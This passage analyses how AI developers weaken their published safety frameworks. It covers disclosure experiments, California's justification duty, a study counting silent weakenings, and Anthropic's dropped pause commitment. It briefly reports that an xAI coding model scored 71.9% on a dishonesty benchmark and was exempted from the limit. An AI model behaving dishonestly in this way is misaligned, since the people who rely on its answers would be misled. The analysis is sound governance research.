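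Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the recipients of advice worse off. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes their experiment in detail. The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds each from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value.

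The experimenters paid some advisers more when their estimator guessed accurately. They paid the others more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. Some of the estimators paired with these conflicted advisers didn't know about the conflict, while the rest learned of it from a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
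|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of a guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's average earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed inflated their advice by another $4. The estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the extra inflation, so their guesses were less accurate than when they didn't know about the conflict. They also earned less and the advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

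Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect he calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in two further studies.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. Participants tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. When the conflict was disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses missed by more than when it was undisclosed. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of local houses, about which participants had much better information. Each estimator had the same adviser for four rounds, so an adviser could gain or lose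 a reputation. The advisers also wrote out the disclosure by hand. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when their conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Cain reports effects on earnings similar to those in the first experiment.

Other researchers found that disclosure can work. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could form reputations and their listeners learned the true values afterwards. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah argued that disclosure helps in medicine because doctors have a strong norm of putting patients first.

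Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value within a very narrow range, so an adviser who went outside it had plainly lied, and the feedback often exposed this. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who chose to punish could be sure that a bad adviser would pay. In the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, an adviser could have sincerely believed an inflated figure, and so could deny having lied. (Cain was defending his own earlier work here, but Church and Kuang conceded the point about certain punishment.)

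On this account, having to publish a reason should deter companies from weakening their commitments when outsiders can catch and punish a false one. Outsiders can partly check a claim that a rival already sells a model with similar abilities, but they usually can't tell whether the old safeguard added nothing to safety unless the company publishes its tests. Most reasons for weakening a commitment will probably resemble the coin jars more than Koch and Schmidt's narrow ranges, because the risks are uncertain enough for executives to believe whatever suits the company.

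The analogy is far from exact, because the advisers disclosed an incentive, while a developer has to explain a decision. The listeners also had to act on the advice at once, while the public can wait for experts to examine the developer's reason. Of the two mechanisms, moral licensing seems more likely to apply to developers. Staff who are uneasy about weakening a commitment may object less if they can tell themselves that the company has told everyone. An experiment that Cain ran with Moore also suggests that a warning about motives does little to protect readers. They gave 112 students a figure for the population of the United States that was 50% too high or too low, and similar figures for other questions. Telling the students that someone had chosen the figures to push their answers up or down did not significantly change how much the figures swayed them. If readers of a framework behave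 the same way, a self-serving reason could remove much of the loss even when everyone knows whose interests it serves.

Concern for reputation may not deter an AI developer from weakening its commitments. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a client who gets bad advice is harmed by it and has good reason to switch advisers, whereas an AI developer's customers may gain from a weakened commitment because they get a more capable model sooner. The risk of a catastrophe falls mostly on other people.

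Cain adds that people will go out of their way to avoid the conditions that trigger a duty to disclose, even when doing so is burdensome. A developer could do this by splitting a change into edits that each look immaterial. It could also promise less to begin with. A company that expects to have to justify every weakened commitment has a reason to write "we may test" in its first framework, since it would then never have to explain a change from "will" to "may". A strong justification duty could therefore protect existing commitments but discourage new ones.

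### Who reads the reason and what they can do about it

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eight American disclosure policies to find out why some change behaviour and others don't. They describe a cycle in which an organisation publishes information, people take it in and act differently, and the organisation notices and changes what it does. Any of these steps can fail. People are more likely to use information if it helps them with something they want, reaches them when they are deciding, and is easy to understand.

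Their best example is the letter grade for hygiene that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post in their windows since 1998. Diners see the grade while deciding where to eat and can go elsewhere. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and fewer people were hospitalized for food-related illnesses. The data sheets that employers must provide about hazardous chemicals did much worse. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of them, and a worker who did understand still had to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

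A justification for a changed safety framework looks more like the data sheet. It appears up to a month after the change, on the company's website, where most chatbot users will never open it. Judging it takes expertise, and it gives no grade that readers could compare across companies.

However, readers other than ordinary customers can also put pressure on a developer. *Full Disclosure* describes political routes, such as community groups using mortgage data to press banks to change their lending. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups could do the same for safety frameworks by reading the justifications closely and explaining them to everyone else. A large corporate customer could ask about a weakening when it renews a contract. In the model, these intermediaries raise q₁ by spreading the news and lower m by showing where a reason is weak. The duty gives them justifications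 to examine, but it doesn't fund their work or ensure that anyone listens to them.

Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, list six features of problems that disclosure can solve. One is clearly present here, since a company that wants to keep a commitment usually can. Another is that people agree on how to measure improvement, but outsiders still disagree about whether a given revision weakened a framework at all. A third is that it is acceptable for some people to be better protected than others. Fung and colleagues give leaded petrol as a case where this was not acceptable. Congress could have required labels and let drivers choose, but it banned lead because it would not leave some communities more exposed than others. Unequal protection is even less acceptable for catastrophic risk from AI, because if one developer releases a dangerous model, people who chose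 a more careful developer are exposed to it as well.

Fung and colleagues also insist on substantial penalties and vigorous enforcement, because organisations have many reasons to minimise or distort what they disclose. But enforcement can't improve a weak justification that is already truthful.

Disclosure may also leave a developer unsure how it has done. A company can easily tell whether it has complied with a standard. Disclosure sends a more ambiguous signal, according to *Full Disclosure*, because the company has to work out from other people's reactions whether it has behaved acceptably. Since SB 53 sets no minimum standard, a developer has to rely mostly on those reactions. If it publishes a justification and hears nothing, readers may have accepted the reason or never seen it. Either way, the developer is likely to conclude that it can weaken its commitments again with little consequence.

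## How often frameworks have been weakened, and how much of it was disclosed

A duty to publish a justification should matter most for weakenings that few people would otherwise notice. Stelling and colleagues found several of these when they scored the twelve frameworks, but only two companies revised their texts during that work. Zhu's *Silent Revision*, a preprint from September 2026, is much broader. It is the first systematic attempt to count weakenings across the industry and to measure how many of them a reader could discover from the developers' own accounts of what they changed.

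Zhu gathered the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, 43 files in total, together with the accompanying changelogs, announcements and redlines (copies that mark every insertion and deletion). Five developers had never published a second numbered version. The other seven had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them in detail. Anthropic had published redlines for five of the other seven revisions, so by Zhu's definition those five contained no silent changes.

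### Tracing a commitment from one version to the next

Zhu compared the old and new versions one commitment at a time, counting any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the new version for commitments that had no counterpart in the old one. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters the commitment in any of six respects, including its scope and its consequence. California's law uses the phrase "material modification" without defining it and applies it to the framework as a whole, so a change can be material by Zhu's definition without triggering the legal duty.

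For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's revision account and nothing else. The change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment moved, and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account points to the right group of commitments but leaves out the direction or the substance. It is silent if the account doesn't point to it at all. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify, and Zhu calculates it in two ways:

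strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in February 2026, contained 86 material changes. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 31% (27 of 86).

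These are high figures for a revision that Anthropic explained in more than 14,000 words, and Stelling and colleagues cite the same revision as proof that a company can change its framework openly. Both descriptions are fair. In its account, Anthropic said that it had given up its unilateral pause commitment and explained why, but it did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits had moved to a separate compliance document.

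Across the eight traced revisions that came with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) went unannounced on the strict reading, and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. Even on the strict reading, Zhu counted a change as announced if the developer described only the group it belonged to, as long as the stated direction was right.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer loosens three related promises and mentions none of them, that can count as three silent changes or one. When Zhu counted by section of the document and treated a section as announced if the account clearly identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

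### What developers told their readers

Meta disclosed its best-known weakening plainly. An entry in the changelog for its April 2026 framework reads: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" Readers can see the direction of the change without consulting the old document. Meta was less open a year earlier, when it replaced the version 1.1 file without changing the version number. Copies downloaded in February 2025 and at the end of March could therefore contain different commitments. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, while the replacement covered only those that exceed them.

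Google DeepMind partly announced the change to its threshold for AI research, which removed the baseline years and the example of a twofold acceleration. In its post about the revision, the company wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels. Readers would learn that the definitions had changed, but would probably assume they had become more precise, when this one had become vaguer. Zhu found 17 weakenings in that revision, none of which Google DeepMind clearly announced. The company clearly announced three of the seven strengthenings.

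OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside testing when it updated its framework in April 2025, and none of the twelve numbered items in the changelog mentions the change. The first version, from December 2023, said OpenAI would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, to make testing deeper. Version 2 replaced this with a clause that lets OpenAI use third-party evaluation at its discretion.

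One of those twelve items does disclose OpenAI's new competitor clause, which applies if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. That change was arguably more controversial than the omitted one, which makes deliberate concealment seem less likely. The omission looks more like an oversight in summarising the main themes of a rewrite, but either way the summary didn't tell the public about the change.

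xAI has given its readers the least. Zhu found no account of any kind for any of its four revisions, so there is nothing to calculate a rate from. The most recent one matters most, because California's justification duty was in force by then. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for deploying a model. One was the MASK limit on dishonesty, and the other required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company also listed the public tests it used for dangerous knowledge and let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

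Six months later, xAI (2026) had dropped both limits. It now promises to proceed with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but it does not publish the level of risk it would judge unacceptable. It "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks for weapons-related knowledge, but it does not name any. It still lists employee escalation as a way to spot incidents, but it no longer promises staff anonymity. xAI strengthened other parts of the text, adding large-scale manipulation to the risks it assesses and promising a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Zhu counted 24 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 10 new commitments.

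The June document contains no changelog or justification, and no justification has been found elsewhere, though xAI may have posted one on X. xAI evidently considered itself covered by California's law, since it said in December that its framework complied, and it could hardly call the removal of its only numerical limits on deployment immaterial. Unless it published its reasons somewhere by 30 July, it seems to have missed the statutory deadline. A written explanation may still exist out of public view. The new text takes its risk categories and much of its vocabulary from the EU code of practice, and as a signatory of the code's safety chapter, xAI must give the EU's AI Office a changelog.

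### Three-quarters of changes to existing commitments were weakenings

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. The table lists the twelve revisions by date, with Zhu's figures for each. The last two columns give the strict and lenient silent revision rates.

| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened | New commitments | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
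|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 57 | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| xAI, February 2025 | 1 | 100% | 0 | No account | No account |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 32 | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 27 | 63% | 7 | No account | No account |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 23 | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 4 | 25% | 5 | No account | No account |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 13 | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
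| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 60 | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 24 | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 16 | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 34 | 71% | 10 | No account | No account |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The overall share stays between 67% and 78% whichever of the seven companies is left out, so no single company accounts for the result. The result also doesn't depend much on Zhu's rule of counting mixed changes as weakenings, since the share is 70% without those changes.

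The 75% figure covers only commitments that a developer already had, but the same revisions also introduced 173 new ones. If every addition counted as an improvement, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That is probably too generous, because a new commitment can be as weak as "we may consider", and a company can add several reporting promises while dropping the one that would have stopped a release. Still, a framework could be stricter overall even if most of its old promises have become weaker. Counting changes can't settle whether it is, because Zhu's method gives the end of Anthropic's pause commitment the same weight as a longer gap between two reviews.

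Stelling and colleagues reached a similar finding by scoring whole frameworks against fixed criteria and comparing the scores before and after revisions. In its August 2025 revision, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted testers unredacted copies of its publications. In February xAI had also committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" of an imminent threat, but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had listed four kinds of information it would use to monitor released models, but replaced the list with the words "post-market monitoring". It also began allowing itself to weigh a model's risk against what competitors had already released. Each of these changes lowered the company's score or weakened its commitments.

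They also noticed that OpenAI had dropped a commitment. The first version of its framework conceded that the categories of risk it tracked were almost certainly incomplete, and provided for a dedicated workstream to look for new ones. Nine of the twelve developers now score zero on commitments of this kind, and the other three score no higher than 10%.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Zhu guided the coding with worked examples that included some of the weakenings Stelling and colleagues had found at Google DeepMind and xAI. But Stelling's team had identified those without Zhu's method, and anyone can check the quotations. We can be about as sure that particular commitments became weaker as of anything in this field, but less sure of the exact percentages.

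### Whether developers are quieter about weakenings

On the strict reading, developers did not announce 70% of their weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of their strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 2%. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unannounced.

So developers point readers towards the right part of the framework about equally often in both cases, but they are less likely to make clear that a change was a weakening. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. It now promises one at least every twelve months. In its changelog it described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which is true and doesn't reveal that the reviews became less frequent. (California and the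 EU code both expect a review at least once a year, so here a legal minimum seems to have displaced a stricter voluntary promise.)

The 2% figure overstates the certainty of the result because it treats every change as independent. One team writes the changelog for a whole revision, so its habits affect dozens of changes at once. Comparing weakenings with strengthenings within each revision avoids some of this problem, and the gap runs in the expected direction in seven of the eight revisions. But several of those comparisons rest on very few strengthenings. OpenAI's revision had two, and Anthropic's version 3.0 had four, with a gap of only 77% to 75%.

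Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first, from research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, is that specialists see only their own part of what an organisation does. The people who write a changelog would then record what they meant to change and overlook the rest, which would explain gaps but not a tilt towards hiding weakenings. The second is that organisations present a respectable formal structure to outsiders and say less about where they depart from it. Zhu thinks the tilt fits the second explanation but does not claim that anyone concealed anything on purpose, since staff who are proud of a new safeguard may write more about it. The tilt shows up on only one of the two readings, so the evidence for anything beyond ordinary incompleteness is fairly thin.

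Longer explanations seem to help little. The strict rate was 70% for revisions that a developer described in prose and 61% for those with an itemised changelog. With only eight revisions, that difference could easily be chance. The number of items in the account was a better guide to disclosure than the number of words. Microsoft gave six items and did not clearly announce 86% of its changes, while OpenAI gave twelve and did not clearly announce 57%, although OpenAI had twice as many changes to report.

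Only redlines dealt with the problem, partly because a marked-up copy by definition shows every edit. As a check, Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the changelog and version history published with it didn't give a clear account of two. Even the redline didn't explain whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the commitments, and readers still had to separate the five from corrected dates and other minor edits. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest.

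### How reliable the counts are

Zhu is the study's only author and the only person who coded the commitments. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass through all 710 rows of data. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Later checks used more Claude models, some of which were not shown the existing codes. Anthropic's models therefore helped to judge its own framework and those of its competitors, and no other company's model repeated the work. Zhu had also written the coding rules and knew the hoped-for result.

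The models agreed well on most questions. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On a sample of fifty rows, two further models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes for whether a change was material, and 0.92 for its direction. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion.

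Most of those disagreements are about whether a change was announced or partly announced, but the line between partly announced and silent has also been unstable. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the rows on which the coders differed, mainly because about 80 changes moved from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Other models that coded the sample also produced somewhat lower figures than Zhu did, with strict rates of 52% and 55% against Zhu's 58%, and weakening shares of 78% and 77% against 85%.

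It seems safe to conclude that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings and that developers did not clearly identify a large share of those weakenings. The lenient rate is much less reliable. It is also unclear whether any of these numbers is unusually high, because nobody has applied the same method to other documents, such as privacy policies or another industry's safety rules. Zhu has released the documents and the coding so that others can redo the work, and the most useful next step would be for a second team of human coders to do so.

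### Weakenings that version comparisons miss

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does a less formal version of this work in real time. Its AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. As Zhu points out, it doesn't calculate rates or test its coding, but journalists can learn of a change from the log while it is still news. The group also tracks promises with deadlines. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the group's finding that xAI had missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final framework.

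Monitors can also catch a developer that interprets its framework narrowly without changing the text. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which cites a Watchtower analysis, xAI released a model called Grok Code Fast 1 a week after it published a framework with the 50% limit on dishonesty. The model scored 71.9%, and xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit, which xAI had removed by the following summer.

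Comparing versions of the framework would reveal only the last of these steps. But the first arguably weakened the commitment more, because it established that the company could exempt a model by describing its purpose. A developer that reads a commitment narrowly hasn't modified its framework, so it doesn't have to publish a justification, though it could be accused of breaking the framework.

### Before and after 1 January 2026

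If the California law deters weakening, developers might have weakened fewer of their commitments after it took effect. Zhu split the twelve revisions at that date. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the date (113 of 144) and 72% after (117 of 162). The strict silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%, and the lenient rate from 23% to 35%.

These figures don't show whether the law worked. The two groups contain different companies, with OpenAI appearing only before the date and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only after it. The three companies that revised their frameworks both before and after the date moved in different directions. Google DeepMind's weakening share fell from 74% to 38%, while Anthropic's rose from 82% to 93% and xAI's from 59% to 71%.

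The hundreds of changes also amount to far fewer independent observations, because a company decides on each revision as a whole and the commitments in it tend to be strengthened or weakened together. Leaving out Anthropic's version 3.0 alone would cut the later weakening share from 72% to 60%. Across individual revisions, the share ranges from 25% to 100% before the date and from 38% to 93% after it. A rough calculation suggests that, with six revisions on each side and that much spread, the average share would have had to fall by about 30 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A law that prevented one weakening in ten would be worthwhile, but its effect would be too small to detect in these data.

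The date the law took effect is an imprecise dividing line. Governor Newsom signed it three months earlier, which gave developers time to adjust early and a reason to rush unpopular changes through before they would have to justify them. There is little sign that they rushed changes through, since the one traced revision from those months, xAI's of 30 December, weakened a single commitment. Naver, a South Korean company, may not fall under the California law.

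Some of the later revisions may be to documents that the legal duty to publish a justification doesn't cover. Since December 2025 Anthropic has maintained a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the framework's wording on updates closely follows the California statute. If Anthropic treats the Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal framework, the duty may never have applied to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Zhu traced. OpenAI published a similar companion document in May 2026.

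In the 2 March 2026 changelog of its compliance document, Anthropic explained that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this explanation whether the tiers became stricter. Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the portal that hosts the document, so readers can't compare the versions either.

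### Why deterred changes leave no trace

Even a much larger collection of revisions would not show the changes that developers considered and then dropped because they would have had to justify them publicly. Suppose an executive proposes changing "we will not release the model" to "we aim not to release it". The policy team replies that the company would have to publish a reason, nobody can think of one that would withstand press coverage, and the executive drops the idea. The law has deterred the change, as its supporters hoped, but the published record is the same as if nobody had proposed it.

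Zhu traced roughly 540 existing commitments and found that about 230 had not materially changed. The duty to publish a justification may have prevented changes to some of these or to none, but we can't tell which from the published texts.

Partial deterrence is even harder to see. A company that planned to delete a promise but only softened it was partly deterred, yet it adds one weakening to Zhu's count, just as a deletion would. If a company postpones a revision entirely, that revision is missing from the data, and the share of weakenings among the remaining revisions could rise or fall. A company that writes a weak first framework to avoid having to justify changes later has no earlier version to compare it with.

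The most direct evidence would be the companies' own dated drafts, which would show which weakenings staff proposed, which survived, and whether the need to publish a reason came up when someone withdrew one. Boards and safety committees presumably keep some record of these discussions, and a lawsuit or an investigation by the Attorney General could uncover it. Interviews with policy staff would be easier to get but weaker evidence, because staff have an interest in saying that the rules they administer make a difference.

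With more time, published texts could support a better test than a single before-and-after comparison. Many frameworks include promises about risks outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, such as political manipulation, and a company can probably weaken those without giving a reason. If companies began to weaken the covered promises less than the uncovered ones in the same documents, the duty to publish a justification would be a plausible cause, because the same competition and release dates affect both kinds. Developers whose revenue is too low for the duty to apply could provide a similar comparison. New York's law is less promising for such a test because the largest developers it will cover already have to justify their changes in California.

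Such a test would need coders to rate how serious each weakening is without knowing when the developer made it. Without these ratings, a law that stopped developers from abandoning their most important promises, while they kept weakening minor ones, would appear to have had no effect.

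## How the public, researchers and staff reacted to announced weakenings

Readers can't tell from published frameworks which weakenings a developer considered but dropped for fear of having to explain them. Weakenings that went ahead are easier to study. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, probably the best-known promise in any safety framework, and explained the decision at length. Every other developer could see what consequences Anthropic faced after the announcement.

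### The pause commitment and its replacement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

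From October 2024, the promise had an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic also used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

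| | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or deployment | No promise to pause |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic needn't adopt the stronger ones unless it has a clear lead |
| Protecting a future model from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic makes a written case that the risk is acceptable | No threshold at this level |
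| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Plans for later safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months |

The last two rows list what Anthropic offered in exchange. In each Risk Report, the company estimates the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and gives its reasons for going ahead. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer does this in a structured way. The roadmap lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. But the company sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It has to bring in outside reviewers only for extremely capable models.

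### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said three problems together had made its old policy unworkable. First, tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that it was high. Second, politicians had shifted their focus from safety rules to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the think tank RAND's judgement that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

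If Anthropic had kept its promise under these conditions, it might have had to stop while its rivals carried on. The company argued that this could lead to "a world that is less safe" because less careful developers would set the pace, Duffy and Eadicicco reported for CNN in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Anthropic would also have lost the influence and advanced models it needs for safety research.

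Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a much longer defence on the same day. He thinks the old thresholds were distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop for years, so they felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't, though he doesn't believe they made any unreasonable calls. The higher requirements also gave engineers little to work towards, because nobody could see how to meet them in time. He compares this to running five kilometres, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record.

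Karnofsky doesn't accept that Anthropic pausing alone would have worked as an alarm. He thinks that, with ambiguous evidence, Anthropic would have looked deluded and its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He allows that a pause might be right in some future circumstances but doubts anyone could specify them well in advance.

### Do the reasons support the change?

The case against promising safeguards that nobody can build is strong. However, the quotation from RAND is about its Security Level 5, while Williams and Freund identify Level 4 as the standard that moved into the industry recommendations. Level 4 may also be out of reach for a company working alone, as Karnofsky thinks, but the quotation doesn't show that.

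The argument about rivals has a different weakness. Anthropic already had an exception for rivals with weaker safeguards, so it could have kept the promise and invoked the exception when needed. Williams and Freund answer that this would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even when they added a lot. Karnofsky adds that a developer that abandons a promise at the last moment teaches everyone that such promises last only until they are inconvenient. Both points are reasonable, but version 3.0 doesn't remove the temptation. Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little risk, as long as its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, approve the report.

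Anthropic could also have promised to pause if the other leading developers did. Karnofsky objects that Anthropic can't see what its rivals are doing internally and might bind itself to something burdensome that helps nobody. That is a better reason to draft such a clause carefully, and perhaps to have an outside body decide when the condition is met, than to leave the clause out.

Several critics also object that Anthropic treats the political climate as something it cannot change. Williams and Freund argue that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has supported SB 53 and given $20 million to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But its critics wanted its leaders to say publicly that a coordinated pause would be desirable, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has consistently argued against pausing.

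Together, the reasons make a much stronger case for narrowing the promise than for dropping it. Anthropic could have replaced the unattainable safeguards with attainable ones and kept a commitment to stop if it failed to put those in place. Karnofsky would reply that even this could force a bad decision in circumstances nobody foresaw, but that is true of any promise.

### Reporters, researchers, staff and users

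Anthropic presented version 3.0 as an update that kept what had worked, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't regard the change as a U-turn. Most reporters described it differently. TIME wrote that the company was dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy, and CNN wrote in its headline that it had ditched its core safety promise. Reporters also passed on the company's reason. Semafor gave one of its three short paragraphs on the change to the argument that a company shouldn't bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

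Outside researchers were divided, and some changed their views as they read. Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative but became more positive after they studied the policy closely. They came to think that admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. A detailed explanation can therefore reduce the reputational damage from a weakening, at least among readers patient enough to work through it. Williams and Freund had also doubted from the start that Anthropic would ever pause, so it had less of their trust to lose.

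The fullest record of the criticism is *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026 by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to act on it, and he doesn't think the company should pause merely because it once said it would. But he argues that it broke promises that people had relied on, and that it should face consequences even if breaking them was right. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a similar view. He calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says that Anthropic should never have published it.

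Much of the anger is about how Anthropic's employees had used the promise. Habryka says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was only saying the conditions were clear and never claimed that they couldn't change. That is a fair reading of his words, but a reader at the time could easily have taken them as a promise that the conditions wouldn't.

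Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried about losing the old thresholds. Crossing one would have halted development, and everyone would have noticed. Without them, he told TIME, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people. He liked the emphasis on risk reports and public roadmaps, but the reports are published on a schedule and don't halt development.

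Anthropic's staff mostly defended the new policy in public, sometimes with regret. Drake Thomas, an employee who had read the drafts, called version 3.0 a substantial improvement but wrote of "something like mourning or grief" for the original. He conceded that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

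There is hardly any evidence of how ordinary users reacted. One reader commented under Mowshowitz's post that they had stopped taking anything Anthropic published at face value, but people who comment there are not typical customers.

### Complaints and measurable losses

Anthropic mostly faced criticism, and the harm from that is hard to measure. A measurable loss would be a resignation letter that cites version 3.0, for example, or a candidate who turned down a job or a customer who cancelled a contract because of it. Karnofsky has remarked that he saw many general claims that people had made important decisions based on the old promise, but few specific ones.

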